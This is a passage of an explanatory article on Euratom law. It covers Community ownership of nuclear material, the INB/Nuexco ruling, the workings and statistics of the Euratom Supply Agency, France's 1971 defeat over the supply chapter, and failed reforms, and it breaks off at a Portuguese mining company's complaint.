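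In 1993 INB decided to earn money from part of the stock, using a Swiss trader, Nuexco Exchange, as an intermediary to American power stations. INB would transfer ownership of the uranium to a buyer, who would pay a royalty and later return a similar batch. This resembles a loan of money, where the borrower spends the notes and repays with different ones. INB bore the risk that the return delivery would never come.

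Nuexco had already given the Swiss bank UBS a claim over all its goods and any revenue from them, including uranium it obtained from INB. In 1992 Nuexco's American affiliate, Nuexco Trading Corporation, had also made a supply-and-return deal with Texas Utilities Electric, which ran a nuclear power station. The affiliate went bankrupt in 1995, and proceedings against Nuexco Exchange began a little over a year later. INB, UBS and Texas Utilities all claimed the uranium.

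INB lost in the regional court in Osnabrück and appealed to the higher court in Oldenburg. There it argued that Euratom's rules had prevented the uranium from passing to Nuexco, because Urenco had enriched it inside the Community. Unusually, INB was in effect relying on its own failure to ask the European Commission for permission. Also, if the Community owned the uranium, INB did not own it either. INB's best hope would have been to show that the transfer was void, so it still had the holder's right of use under Article 87.

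The Oldenburg court put eleven questions to the Court of Justice, which eu.caselaw.bg's *Дело C-123/04* (2006), an entry in a Bulgarian case-law database, lists in English. The court wanted to know whether enrichment counts as "processing" under Article 75 and whether a foreign company becomes a Community undertaking by having uranium enriched or stored in Germany. It also asked whether a contract is invalid without the Commission's prior consent, which Article 73 requires for some contracts with foreign parties. Three questions concerned ownership directly:

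- whether "produced" in Article 86 includes enrichment
- whether someone can acquire ownership under the German Civil Code of material that belongs to the Community
- whether the right of use under Article 87 is a kind of property right that exists alongside those in the Code

Article 86 covers material that someone produces or imports, so Community ownership depends partly on what counts as production. If enriching natural uranium is not production, a European utility's uranium could go through a European plant and arguably never become Community property.

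On 12 September 2006 the Court's Grand Chamber, which hears its more important cases, ruled that enrichment is processing, so Article 75 can cover it. *Uranium enrichment comes within "processing" under Euratom Treaty* (Times Higher Education, 2006) reproduces the rulings. The customer need not get the same uranium back, as long as the returned material corresponds in quality and quantity to what the customer supplied. This matters because enrichers do not keep each customer's uranium apart. The Article 75 exemption also applies when the enricher acquires title to the natural uranium on delivery and transfers title to the enriched uranium to the customer at the end.

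The Court then held that most of Euratom's other rules did not apply to INB. A foreign company does not become a Community undertaking by supplying raw material to a European enricher and taking enriched uranium from it, or by storing, buying or selling enriched uranium in Europe. The prior consent rule in Article 73 does not apply when every party to an agreement about stored uranium is foreign.

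These rulings answered five of the eleven questions but none of the three on ownership, presumably because Article 75(c) had made those unnecessary. If the ownership chapter did not apply to INB's uranium, the Court did not need to say what Community ownership meant under German law.

The Court ruled against the Commission more broadly than INB's case required. The Commission had intervened to argue that all enrichment contracts should pass through the Agency, according to Agence Europe's *Uranium enrichment contracts between EU companies and third countries* (2006). The Court required foreign customers and their European enrichers only to notify the Agency.

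The ruling left the Oldenburg court to decide who owned the uranium. Nuclear Engineering International judged that the court would probably give no weight to INB's Euratom argument. For UBS and Texas Utilities, this removed the danger that a European treaty would defeat their claims, but they still had to show that Nuexco had obtained the uranium from INB in a way that let it pass rights on to them.

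Other lenders could be fairly confident in treating foreign-owned uranium as ordinary collateral, even if it was in a European warehouse. A bank lending to a European utility had no such assurance, because the utility's enriched uranium belongs to the Community. The bank could take security over the utility's right of use only if national law allows a borrower to pledge that kind of right, and the Court had left this question unanswered.

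### What sort of ownership is it?

Paragraph 903 of the German Civil Code, which the Oldenburg court cited, lets an owner deal with a thing as they like and exclude everyone else, within the limits of the law and other people's rights. The Community can do neither with a utility's fuel in the normal course of business. Legal writers have therefore questioned since the early 1960s whether the Community is an owner in any ordinary sense. Vassanelli quotes Bohm's 1962 article *Ownership of Nuclear Materials in Euratom*, which called the Community's ownership "devoid of all legal characteristics of the traditional institution of ownership". Bohm thought one could understand it only in relation to the member states' national law.

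One answer is that the Community has real property with most of the rights removed. The treaty's wording supports this, since Article 86 uses the words "property" and "right of ownership", and Article 57 avoids having the Agency buy ownership of material the Community already owns. The account is also set up as though a transfer had taken place, because the Community owes the holder the value of the material when it takes title. Article 75(c) is perhaps the best evidence. It exempts foreign customers' material from the ownership chapter, even though that material is already exempt from the supply rules and remains subject to safeguards. This exemption removes the Community's title and the account that goes with it, so the drafters evidently expected title to have some effect that foreign customers would want to avoid.

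Bohm's objection remains serious, because an owner who cannot use a thing, profit from it or normally get it back has little. But lawyers accept that an owner can give up most of the rights of ownership and still be the owner. A landowner who grants a 999-year lease for a token rent still owns the land, and the law treats the tenant as having a valuable interest of their own. On this view, the Community is like the landowner, the utility is like the tenant, and the right in Article 87 is a new type of property right that the treaty created. German lawyers would have some trouble with this, since German law recognises only a closed list of property rights.

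Another view is that "ownership" is a name for public authority over dangerous material. The Community's title lasts only while the material is within its safeguards, whereas a private owner does not lose a house when building inspections stop. Article 2 also lists exercising the right of ownership among the Community's public tasks. If this view is right, a German utility could own its fuel under the Civil Code while the Community had separate powers over it, and the answer to the Oldenburg court's question about whether someone else could acquire civil ownership would be yes.

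The Community's main powers, however, come from sources other than its ownership. The Agency's option and its exclusive right to conclude contracts come from the supply chapter, and they extend to natural uranium, which the Community does not own. Inspection and the power to withdraw material also have a separate source and extend to natural uranium. Special fissile material does face a stricter export rule than natural uranium, because its export must go through the Agency, but Article 59 bases that rule on the type of material and does not mention who owns it. If title is a bundle of public powers, it is hard to name one that the Community would lose by giving up title.

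That is the main argument for the remaining view, that title is only a label. Vassanelli came close to this view when he wrote that consumers exercise all economic controls over the materials, and that the advantages and disadvantages of ownership come down to these controls. He also argued that common ownership limits users only where they would otherwise break the treaty, so a government that planned to comply gave up nothing by agreeing to it.

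Yet Vassanelli recommended keeping common ownership. He thought it had spared countries with little nuclear material an inferior position in Euratom, and that it made outside nuclear powers less reluctant to share material and knowledge. He also hoped it would encourage the Community to develop a system of direct inspection. Once that system worked and every member felt sure of its share of the benefits, he suggested, the members might renegotiate the treaty and give ownership to the national governments. These reasons are political, and ownership in name only could serve some of them. They do not show that title changes anyone's rights in court.

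A bankrupt utility is the clearest test of whether the legal dispute matters. Suppose its only valuable asset is €60 million of unused fuel. If the Community's title is a label, or a public power that does not affect civil ownership, the fuel belongs to the utility and its creditors can have it sold, subject to the Agency's role in the contract. If the Community is the real owner and the right of use is a property right, the creditors can have that right sold. A buyer should pay almost the full €60 million, since the right is unlimited and any gain in value goes to the holder. The creditors would lose heavily only if the Community's title were real and the right of use were personal to the utility, so that nobody could sell or pledge it.

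Article 57 counts against that last possibility, because it treats rights of use as something the Agency can acquire by contract. It does not settle how a national insolvency court would treat a bank's claim over those rights. The Court of Justice relied on the ownership chapter in 1978, in Ruling 1/78 on the Community's part in an international convention, but that case did not concern creditors. The Council could settle the point under Article 90, but only on a proposal from the Commission and with the agreement of every member state.

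## How does the Supply Agency work?

A European power company rarely notices that the Community owns its enriched uranium, but it cannot buy fuel without the Supply Agency. The Agency must sign nearly every contract to supply nuclear material, including natural uranium.

The treaty required the Agency to collect producers' offers and users' orders, match them, and share out any material in short supply. In practice, buyers and sellers agree on terms themselves and send the Agency the finished contract to sign.

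### A trading company on paper

The Agency opened on 1 June 1960 and has been based in Luxembourg since 2004. It has legal personality and financial autonomy, so it can sign contracts and run a budget in its own name. However, under the treaty's chapter on *Supplies*, the European Commission issues directives to the Agency, appoints its Director-General and can veto its decisions. A company that objects to how the Agency has used its powers can go to the Commission, which must decide within a month.

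The drafters had something like a trading company in mind. Article 54 provides for the Agency to have capital, most of which must belong to the Community and the member states, and for rules on its commercial management. It also allows a charge on transactions to cover the Agency's costs. According to the Agency, its present finances date from 1960, when the Council postponed this charge indefinitely, so the EU budget has to cover the costs.

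The Euratom Supply Agency had 17 staff at the end of 2024, all of them Commission civil servants, according to its *Annual Report 2024* (2025). Its own budget of €270,000 paid for expenses such as computer systems, travel and meetings of its Advisory Committee, through which governments, producers and users give it opinions. The Commission spent another €2.9 million on the Agency, mostly on salaries.

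The Agency's total assets were worth €1.2 million, enough to buy fewer than ten tonnes of uranium at that year's average long-term price. With so few assets, it could not act as a fuel merchant unless its customers paid in advance.

### The market the treaty planned

Article 52 bases the supply system on equal access and bans "all practices designed to secure a privileged position for certain users". It puts this into effect by giving the Agency a right of option on material produced in the member states and the exclusive right to conclude supply contracts for material from inside or outside the Community.

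The Agency's option applies to a producer's output before there is a buyer. A mining company in France, for example, must offer its uranium to the Agency before using, transferring or storing it. If the company also processes the ore, it can choose at which stage of production to make the offer.

When the Agency declines a company's uranium, the company may process it further but must then offer the Agency the product. The company can also ask the Commission for permission to sell abroad, on terms no more favourable than those it offered the Agency. Joint undertakings, the bodies that run common projects, are an exception because under Article 63 their own statutes or agreements determine which users get their output.

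Article 60 describes how the Agency should bring supply and demand together:

1. Users regularly tell the Agency what they need, including the quantity, chemical form, origin, intended use, delivery dates and price. Producers tell it what they can supply and for how long. Contracts may not run for more than ten years unless the Commission agrees.
2. The Agency tells all potential users what is on offer and how much users have asked for. It then sets a deadline for orders.
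3. Once it has the orders, the Agency announces the terms on which it can meet them. It must meet them all unless something legal or practical prevents it.
4. If there is not enough material, the Agency shares it out in proportion to the orders for each offer.

Article 65 extends this procedure to imports. The Agency can choose the country of origin, as long as the user gets conditions at least as favourable as those in its order.

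The same balancing of supply and demand is supposed to set prices. If the Agency finds a seller using prices to favour certain users, it must report this to the Commission, which can reset them. The Council can also fix prices, but only unanimously.

The Agency may not discriminate between users based on how they intend to use the material, unless the use is unlawful or breaks a condition set by a foreign supplier. On its face, this meant the Agency could not refuse a French order on the grounds that the uranium was for a weapon. It could refuse if the uranium came from a country that had sold it for peaceful use only, as the United States did.

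### Sharing out a shortage

Suppose producers offer 100 tonnes of uranium and three utilities order 60, 50 and 40 tonnes. The orders add up to 150 tonnes, so each utility gets two-thirds of what it asked for. In general,

a buyer's share = the amount on offer × the buyer's order ÷ the total of all orders.

The rule is simple and leaves officials no room for favouritism. Its weakness is that a buyer who expects a shortage can gain by ordering too much. If the third utility needs 40 tonnes but orders 80, the total rises to 190 tonnes:

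| Utility | Needs | Receives if all order honestly | Receives if C orders 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 40 | 31.6 |
| B | 50 | 33.3 | 26.3 |
| C | 40 | 26.7 | 42.1 |

C ends up with slightly more than it needs, at the expense of the others. They can foresee this, so they have reason to inflate their orders too. Article 61 partly protects against this by letting the Agency require advance payments as security. This makes a false order expensive, though less so for a rich utility than for a poor one.

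The rule also depends only on orders, so a utility with three years of uranium in storage would get the same fraction of its order as one about to run out.

Article 70 of the Euratom Treaty penalises member states that neglect their own uranium deposits. The Council can find, by a qualified majority, that a state's prospecting and mining remain markedly inadequate even though extraction looks economically justified. That state and its companies then lose equal access to other supplies from inside the Community until it remedies the situation. Without this penalty, a country could leave its uranium in the ground and claim a share of its neighbours'.

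### The exit in Article 66

Article 66 keeps the two exceptions that West Germany won in 1956. A user can ask the Commission to find that the Agency cannot deliver all or part of an order within a reasonable time, or can do so only at excessively high prices. If the Commission agrees, the user may sign contracts directly with suppliers outside the Community.

This exception is narrower than German industry might have wanted. The Commission decides whether the conditions apply, and it also supervises the Agency that the user says has failed. Permission lasts one year, although the Commission can extend it if the problem continues. Users must also show the Commission each proposed contract, and it has a month to object.

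The third exception France had offered, for terms unlike those on the world market, is not among the grounds in Article 66. It would have been much easier to invoke, since terms often differ in some respect.

### How direct dealing became normal

In 1960 uranium was plentiful, and utilities had little need for the Agency to match them with producers. The Agency's first Rules, which the Commission approved on 5 May 1960, let users negotiate directly with producers when supply clearly exceeded demand. In July 1975 the Agency amended the Rules to make direct negotiation the ordinary procedure for ores and source materials. It came to handle contracts for enriched uranium and plutonium in the same way.

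The *Rules of the Supply Agency of the European Atomic Energy Community* (2021), the current version, set out a simplified procedure in which users may invite tenders from producers, traders or other users and "negotiate the supply contract freely". The Agency keeps its exclusive right because Article 9 makes supply contracts void unless the Agency concludes them by signing.

For example, a Spanish utility might agree to buy 150 tonnes of natural uranium a year for eight years from a Canadian mining company. Their contract must name the parties, including the Agency, and specify the quantity, chemical form, country of origin, place of delivery, price and duration. It must also state whether the uranium will be physically moved or only transferred between accounts at a storage site, which the industry calls a book transfer. If the parties do not yet know the country of origin, the utility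 must report it later.

The utility and the mining company sign on Monday 2 March 2026. The contract has no legal force yet. They have ten working days, until 16 March, to send the Agency all the originals with a submission form. The documents arrive on 9 March, so the Agency has until 23 March to decide.

If the Agency asks for more information, its ten working days begin only when it has received everything it needs. If it sent a question on 16 March and received the answer on 18 March, the new deadline would be 1 April. The Agency may refuse the contract if the utility does not reply within ten working days.

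If the Agency approves a contract, it signs it, keeps one original and returns the others with a reference number. It can refuse any contract that might hinder the treaty's objectives, but must give reasons. The company can challenge the refusal, or the lack of a decision, before the Commission.

A twelve-year contract would also need the Commission's authorisation, which the Agency would request. If the parties later change the price or quantity, the Agency must sign the amendment too.

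The Spanish utility still has to turn its uranium into fuel. It hires one company to convert the uranium into a gas, another to enrich it and a third to make fuel rods. These are processing contracts, so the utility only has to notify the Agency within ten working days of signing each one. The Agency acknowledges each contract but does not sign it.

If the utility had bought enriched uranium ready-made, the purchase would have been a supply contract. The Euratom Supply Agency's *Contract management*, a guide for companies, also treats contracts that combine material with enrichment as supply contracts.

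Some trades do not count as supply contracts and so do not need the Agency's signature. Two traders can sell natural uranium to each other without it if neither is a user or a producer in the Community, but they report these deals monthly. The definition of a supply contract is broader for enriched uranium and plutonium, where a trader's involvement is enough to require a signature.

Under this procedure, the Agency has a veto that it must use by a deadline, whereas the treaty had planned for it to be a central buyer. The parties choose each other and set the price, and the Agency can only accept or refuse the contract. But the veto gives it some bargaining power. In its annual report for 2024, the Agency described negotiating specific conditions in a growing number of contracts that looked vulnerable to geopolitical risks. The procedure also gives a public body the price, quantity and origin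 of almost all the nuclear fuel the industry buys, which competing companies would not normally share. The Agency may not disclose the contracts to third parties without the companies' written permission.

### The centralised procedure

Under the 2021 Rules, the Agency can suspend the simplified procedure and switch to a centralised one if it establishes that the regular supply of nuclear materials is in danger. The Rules give two examples of such danger: users cannot get material within a reasonable time, or can get it only at excessively high prices. These are also the conditions of Article 66, so the same emergency could lead the Agency to take control of buying or lead the Commission to release users from that control.

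The switch takes effect when the Agency publishes its decision in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, companies can supply customers outside the Community only after the needs of users inside it have been met. The Rules do not specify who would negotiate with suppliers or how the Agency would allocate the material, so Article 60 and its proportional sharing would presumably apply. The Agency, which has 17 staff and has only ever supervised the market, would then have to run it.

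The effect would also be gradual, because contracts signed before the decision stay under the earlier procedure. In 2025, about 94 per cent of the natural uranium delivered to EU utilities came under multi-year contracts, so a sudden switch would at first affect only a small part of their purchases. It would matter most to a utility that needed a new contract quickly because its supplier had just failed.

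The Agency appears never to have used the centralised procedure. A decision to do so would have to be public, and its list of legal acts, which goes back to 1960, contains none. The most obvious occasion to use it was Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, because several member states had reactors that depended on Russian fuel. The Agency instead urged utilities to find other suppliers and build up stocks, and went on signing contracts one by one. Since utilities already had large stocks, it would have been hard to show that regular supply was in danger.

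### What passes through the Agency

The Euratom Supply Agency published its report on 2025 in July 2026. Its quarterly counts for that year add up to 266 contracts, amendments and notifications, or about five a week, compared with 259 in 2024 and 375 in 2015. These figures overstate how many the Agency signs, because they include processing contracts that it only acknowledges.

EU utilities took delivery of 14,678 tonnes of natural uranium in 2025. At the average prices the Agency published, this uranium cost roughly €2 billion. It came from the following places:

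| Origin | Tonnes | Share | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 5,384 | 36.7% | +14% |
| Kazakhstan | 2,981 | 20.3% | −12% |
| Russia | 2,346 | 16.0% | +7% |
| Uzbekistan | 1,522 | 10.4% | +512% |
| Australia | 1,379 | 9.4% | −6% |
| Namibia | 842 | 5.7% | +476% |
| Other countries | 224 | 1.5% | |
| European Union | 0 | 0% | |

EU mines delivered no uranium, so the Agency's option on ore produced in the member states currently applies to almost nothing. France and West Germany fought over that option in the 1950s.

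Plutonium makes up more of what the Community still produces. In 2025, reactors in France and the Netherlands loaded fuel containing 8,200 kilograms of it. But the 2021 Rules contain no procedure for exercising the Agency's option on any material, and producers need only report their output and stocks when the Agency requests it. Of the Agency's two powers, only the exclusive right to conclude contracts affects ordinary business.

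The EU depends less on imports for enrichment. Plants in the EU supplied 73 per cent of the enrichment that EU utilities bought in 2025, measured in separative work, and Russia supplied 23 per cent. Russia also did about a quarter of the conversion of uranium into gas, the step before enrichment.

Russian deliveries of uranium, conversion and enrichment all rose in 2025, although the Agency had been advising utilities for years to depend less on Russia. Utilities may have agreed to many of these deliveries years earlier, so the increase is weaker evidence against the Agency's influence than it looks.

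New contracts are a better guide, and the Agency's advice seems to have had more effect on them. By the end of 2025, all EU operators of Russian-designed reactors had secured fuel contracts with non-Russian suppliers, according to World Nuclear News' *US, EU bodies report on nuclear fuel market situation* (2026). But the war also gave those operators strong reasons to do so, and it is hard to tell how much the Agency's advice contributed.

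Article 72 of the treaty allows the Agency to build up commercial stocks, and the Commission to order emergency stocks if the Council approves the financing. The Agency has assets of €1.2 million, which is too little to buy a significant commercial stock. The utilities hold their own stocks, which at the end of 2025 were equivalent to 42,522 tonnes of natural uranium, or about three and a half years of average use. Some utilities have enough for a much shorter period, but all can refuel their reactors at least once. Most of this material is in the EU, but some is in other countries, where the EU's governments could not simply order its release.

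## What happened when a government refused to use the Agency?

The Agency can veto only the contracts it receives. In the late 1960s the CEA, the French atomic energy authority, bought and sold enriched uranium and plutonium without telling the Agency. The French government had concluded that the treaty's supply chapter expired at the end of 1964. The Commission took France to the European Court of Justice and won in December 1971, but governments never agreed on what should replace the chapter.

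### A review with no default

Under Article 76, the Council can amend the supply chapter at any time by a unanimous vote, on a proposal from the Commission and after consulting the Parliament. When the treaty's first seven years in force ended on 31 December 1964, the Council was also to either confirm the whole chapter or unanimously adopt new rules.

According to the Commission, confirmation needed only a simple majority. Four of the six governments could therefore keep the chapter, but all six had to agree on a replacement. The Council neither confirmed nor replaced the chapter, and the drafters had not provided for that.

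The review was weaker than the one the German cabinet had demanded in November 1956. Under the German wording, the Agency's monopoly would presumably have ended unless a qualified majority voted to keep it. France had negotiated the weaker version, but would have had a much better case in 1971 under the German one.

At a meeting on 28 November 1964, the Commission proposed that the Council amend the treaty's supply chapter. The amendments would remove the Agency's right of option, though the Council could restore it in a shortage, and would suspend the Agency's exclusive right to conclude contracts during normal periods. At the same meeting, the French representative warned that if the Council did not confirm the chapter by the end of the year, France would consider the legal position "completely uncertain". The Council discussed the proposal in early 1965 without reaching a decision.

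The French position hardened within a year. In November 1965 the government told French public and private companies that the chapter no longer applied, according to *Opinion of Mr advocate-general Roemer* (Roemer, 1971). Roemer was the Court's Advocate-General, who gives the judges an independent opinion before they decide a case. France also stopped sending the Commission annual reports on uranium prospecting and mining, and proposed no members for the Agency's Advisory Committee.

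### The deals the inspectors found

The European Court of Justice's *Judgment of 14. 12. 1971 — Case 7/71* (1971) lists four deals in special fissile material that the CEA made without the Agency:

| Deal | Material | Other party |
|---|---|---|
| Import | 3,555 kg of uranium enriched to 1.15 per cent | The Kahl nuclear centre in West Germany |
| Import | Plutonium, in unstated quantities | A supplier in Canada |
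| Import | 116 kg of plutonium | ENEL, Italy's national electricity company |
| Supply | About 2,000 kg of uranium enriched to 4.7 per cent | CNEN, Italy's nuclear research body |

The Commission also complained that the CEA had not notified the Agency of a contract to process uranium from South Africa.

The uranium from Kahl was barely richer than natural uranium. The plutonium was more sensitive, and the judgment does not record what the CEA wanted it for. Three of the deals had a German or Italian party, which did not inform the Agency either, but the Commission sued only France.

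All this material was of a class that the Community owns under the treaty, and France never claimed that the ownership chapter had lapsed. But ownership did not help the Community's institutions find out that the material was changing hands. Roemer reports that the Commission learned of the deals from inspection reports, and the Commission told the Court that its inspectors had uncovered them in 1968. France had stopped applying the supply chapter but was evidently still letting Euratom check its civil stocks.

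The Commission wrote to the CEA in April 1969, and the CEA replied that it was following a government decision. In January 1970 the Agency questioned a delivery from Britain, and the French government answered that the supply chapter had lapsed on 31 December 1964. The Commission began formal proceedings two months later and went to the Court in March 1971. Roemer noted that this was the first dispute over Euratom law between a Community institution and a member state to reach the Court.

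### Two readings of "after"

France treated the seven years as a deadline. In 1965 the Court had interpreted a similar phrase in the Economic Community's treaty, "when the transitional period has ended", to mean by the end of that period at the latest. France argued that even on a generous reading, a decision made more than six years after the seven had ended could not count as "seven years after" 1958. It also argued that a vote to confirm the old rules would be pointless if they continued without one.

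The Commission replied that the drafters had wanted to try the rules for at least seven years, which would have been impossible if the Council had to replace them sooner. The drafters could also have written an expiry date into the chapter if they had wanted one.

Its best argument came from the voting rules. If the chapter had lapsed on 1 January 1965, a vote to confirm it later that year would have reinstated expired rules by a simple majority, although the treaty required unanimity for new ones. The lower threshold makes sense only if the chapter was still in force when the Council voted.

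According to Brush, Roemer found that the German and Dutch versions of Article 76 clearly ruled out a lapse in January 1965, while the French and Italian versions were less clear. The French government's reading was therefore more reasonable when based on the French text.

### Had anyone really applied the chapter?

France also argued that it could hardly be guilty of ignoring rules that the other members had applied only as a formality. For natural uranium, the Agency treated a contract that a user had negotiated as concluded unless it objected within eight days. France claimed that the Agency had never used even this reduced power to object. It cited a note of November 1960 in which the Agency recognised that its rules were mainly meant to avoid balancing supply and demand in some market conditions.

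The United States was practically the only seller of enriched uranium. The US Atomic Energy Commission wanted to know the user and purpose of each purchase, so the Agency had never combined several users' orders into one contract. France added that one member state had obtained American uranium for a stockpile without the Agency telling other users that might have wanted the same deal.

The Commission said the eight-day check had real force because a contract that bypassed the Agency was void. It added that the Agency surveyed users' needs before each negotiation over how much the Americans would supply, then took part in the talks on terms. But it admitted that the Council, by delaying, had not applied the treaty correctly.

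The Commission and France also disagreed about whether the Community needed a supply monopoly to control nuclear material. The Commission called common supply, supervision and ownership a triptych, with the supply chapter as an indispensable panel. France replied that the safeguards chapter was enough. The facts of the case support France, since inspectors found the contracts that the supply system had missed.

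France also argued that the Commission should have sued the Council for failing to act, and it relied on a 1970 judgment in which the Court had cleared France because a Community institution's inaction had left the law unclear.

### Powers without an expiry date

The Court started from the treaty as a whole and spent little time on the word "after". It reasoned as follows:

1. The member states had created a Community of unlimited duration, with permanent institutions and real powers that the states had transferred to it or given up.
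2. Nobody could presume that those powers had lapsed. They could return to the states only under an express provision of the treaty.
3. Article 76 contained no such provision. Its purpose was to let the Council adapt the supply system to changing circumstances, so the Council's failure to use it could not abolish the system.

A lapse with nothing to replace the chapter would also have interrupted a common policy that Article 2 required the Community to pursue.

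France had objected that this would amount to confirming the chapter without a vote. The Court answered that the old rules remained in force only "on a temporary basis" and that the Council could replace them at any time. This answer is the weakest part of the judgment. France had already pointed out that temporary rules with no time limit are quite different from a temporary measure, and the Court did not explain what would oblige the Council to act.

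Brush offers a practical reason for the result, one the judges did not give. The Agency had signed many long-term supply contracts, and none of them covered what would happen if it ceased to exist. If the chapter had lapsed in 1965, reactor operators across the Community could have lost a party to their fuel contracts.

The Court accepted part of France's argument about formality, agreeing that the Agency's work had not produced a market price for special fissile material. But it held that the Agency had secured equal access for users in different countries, particularly under the Community's 1958 agreement with the United States. In any case, rules remained binding even when market conditions made them less necessary.

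The Court rejected France's defence that the law was uncertain, because France could have sued the Council to settle it. The Commission did not have to show that France had harmed another member state.

France won on one point, the Commission's charge that it had withheld the annual reports on prospecting and mining. The CEA had published its own reports with at least some of the information, and the Commission had never asked for more.

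The Court declared that France had broken the treaty and ordered it to pay the costs. The Court had no power at that time to fine a member state, and the Commission had not asked it to undo the contracts.

### Did France change its behaviour?

France had defied the Agency only selectively from the start. Brush, a lawyer at the US Atomic Energy Commission, writes that the Agency also signed the CEA's contracts for American enriched uranium. After 1964, France kept using the supply arrangements between the United States and the Agency while denying that the Agency had any authority. Brush thought this could have prevented France from making its argument, but apparently nobody raised the point in court.

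There is little evidence of French practice after 1971. In July 1979 France asked the Council to amend the supply chapter under Article 76 and remove the Agency's powers. France had probably accepted the judgment as law by then, since a government that still thought the chapter had lapsed would have had little reason to make this request. The request does not show that the CEA was sending the Agency all its contracts.

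Others were also avoiding the Agency. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision adopting new provisions relating to Chapter VI* (1982) reported, without naming any country, that practices contrary to the Agency's exclusive right had continued to develop. It described companies relying on disputed readings of the exemptions for processing and for dealings between connected companies, or trading through intermediaries, whom the treaty did not mention. Some member states disagreed with the Commission about how far the exemptions went. It also described governments arranging military supplies outside the Community, although Chapter VI does not distinguish between civil and military uses.

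None of these practices required a government to declare the chapter invalid. The judgment seems to have ended open defiance, but companies that wanted to avoid the Agency could still argue that a particular deal fell outside its powers.

### Four failed attempts to rewrite the chapter

| Date | Proposal | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| November 1964 | The Commission: drop the right of option and suspend the exclusive right in normal periods | The Council could not agree |
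| 1970 | The Commission: a simpler version, with some changes that member states had requested | The Council broke off its talks in 1973 to let the new members, Britain, Denmark and Ireland, study the matter |
| July 1979 | France: abolish both of the Agency's rights, replace equal access with non-discrimination and give preference to Community producers | The Commission consulted experts and made a proposal of its own in 1982 |
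| December 1982 | The Commission: abolish the monopoly and check contracts after the parties sign them | The Council never adopted it |

The long gap in the 1970s followed the oil crisis of 1973 and India's nuclear test of 1974. Countries that exported nuclear material became much stricter about how buyers could use it, and the Commission thought reopening the talks would have been difficult. In June 1979 it sent the Council a paper with options to confirm, revise or reinterpret the chapter, but did not choose between them.

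The 1982 proposal went further than the earlier ones. Companies would have been free to make contracts and would have had 15 days to send the Agency a copy. The Commission would then have had a month to object. In place of the monopoly, the proposal would have banned restrictions on moving nuclear material between member states, except those the Community allowed. The rules would have applied only to civil material, and the Commission could have fined companies for breaking them.

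At a public hearing in Strasbourg in January 1984, companies and public bodies were almost unanimously against the changes, according to *Interim Report* (Ippolito, 1984). Most industrial companies liked the idea of formally ending a monopoly that no longer existed in practice, but thought the new controls would give them more work. For example, an enricher would need Commission approval before returning material to a foreign customer, which the existing treaty did not require.

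Ippolito, the Italian member who drafted the European Parliament's report, disliked the proposal for different reasons. He thought the existing rules protected countries with small nuclear industries, which could invoke them in a crisis. Abolishing the Agency's monopoly, he thought, might give the strongest countries a monopoly instead. He also objected to limiting the chapter to civil uses, because he expected France and Britain to gain a privileged market outside it. The energy committee unanimously adopted the motion he presented, which advised Parliament to take no final position and leave the question to the next Parliament.

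Because hardly anyone enforced the monopoly, keeping it caused governments little trouble. France told the Court in 1971 that some governments liked the existing position because it spared them from planning long-term supplies, and that they could still vote to confirm the chapter if a crisis came. Ippolito likewise wrote that governments widely disregarded the rules but always preferred not to tamper with the treaty. The Commission was also cautious because its power to make supply agreements with countries such as the United States, Canada and Australia rested on the monopoly. Any change required unanimous agreement among the governments.

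The treaty's current text on *Provisions for the Encouragement of Progress in the Field of Nuclear Energy* still allows the Council to confirm the chapter "seven years after 1 January 1958". The arrangement the Court called temporary has lasted more than half a century since the judgment.

### Why France turned against its own monopoly

In 1956 France had insisted on the monopoly to secure cheap material and prevent an independent German nuclear industry. It explained its reversal to the Court by saying that circumstances had changed. The drafters had expected a shortage of uranium, but a surplus had appeared, and the United States had allowed exports of enriched uranium for civil use.

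The surplus made the monopoly matter less to everyone, but only France declared that it had ended, because France wanted to sell uranium while the other five governments were buying in the same market. It complained that its partners bought at "dumping" prices on the world market when they could have bought French surpluses at what it considered a normal price. It also thought the Agency should have preferred Community producers when prices were equal.

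France had also built its own enrichment plant to avoid depending on the Americans. The Commission said in court that the plant served the French military programme. It acknowledged that in 1959 it had been unable to accept an offer of enriched uranium from the CEA because of the price. So the Agency had neither bought French material nor steered other buyers towards it. In December 1956 France had sought preferential supplies for its own programme, and by the 1960s it wanted preference for its exports.

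The monopoly had not given France much control over West Germany either. German companies could negotiate their own natural uranium purchases, and the United States decided how much enriched uranium they received. France's claim that inspection was sufficient without the supply chapter would fit a government that no longer needed the monopoly to monitor West Germany, but France was also the defendant and had a legal reason to make the claim.

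France's nuclear weapons programme may also have been a motive. France had tested its first weapon in February 1960, and the Agency's option covered special fissile material whatever its use, so France had reason to welcome the end of the chapter. But member states already kept military supplies away from the Agency without going to court. The deals in the case also appeared in inspection reports, which suggests that the material was then in France's civil system.

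President Charles de Gaulle, back in power since 1958, distrusted European institutions that could overrule governments. In November 1965 France told its companies to disregard the chapter, while its ministers were boycotting the Council in a wider dispute over the powers of the Council and the Commission. The boycott probably made open defiance easier, but it cannot be the whole reason, because France had raised its legal doubts a year earlier and was still trying to abolish the Agency's rights in 1979, ten years after de Gaulle left office.

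The commercial motive fits the record best. France asked for Community producers to be given preference in its 1979 memorandum, as it had in court eight years before. This motive also explains why the CEA bypassed the Agency when dealing with Germany, Italy and Canada but kept the Agency's signature on contracts for American enriched uranium, which the United States supplied through its agreement with Euratom.

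## When has the Agency blocked or changed a deal?

Companies rarely challenge the Agency formally. By 2001, four decades after the Agency opened, the Commission had ruled on only three complaints against it, according to an article by André Bouquet, an Agency official, in the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Law Bulletin No. 68* (2001). One came from a Portuguese mining company, which said the Agency was not using its powers, and two came from a German power company, which objected to how the Agency used them. Both companies then went to court and eventually lost.

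The Agency probably changes more deals than this suggests. It encourages companies to raise any doubts informally before they submit a contract, so they can rewrite a term or drop the deal without a formal refusal. Bouquet says the Agency could, for example, reject a clause that confines uranium to a single reactor, or one that makes resale within the Community depend on the supplier country's consent. He says it might have to accept such a clause if Europe could not get the uranium otherwise.

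### The mining company that wanted a guaranteed sale

Empresa Nacional de Urânio (ENU) produced uranium concentrate in Portugal. The country had no nuclear power stations, so ENU had to export its entire output. Électricité de France (EDF), the French state power company, bought about 73 per cent of it under a long-term contract, and ENU sold the rest on the spot market, where buyers pay the current price for single deliveries. According to the European Court of Justice's *Empresa Nacional de Urânio SA v Commission of the European Communities* (1993), EDF then decided to sign no more long-term contracts, while spot prices fell below ENU's production costs and ENU's stock of unsold uranium grew.

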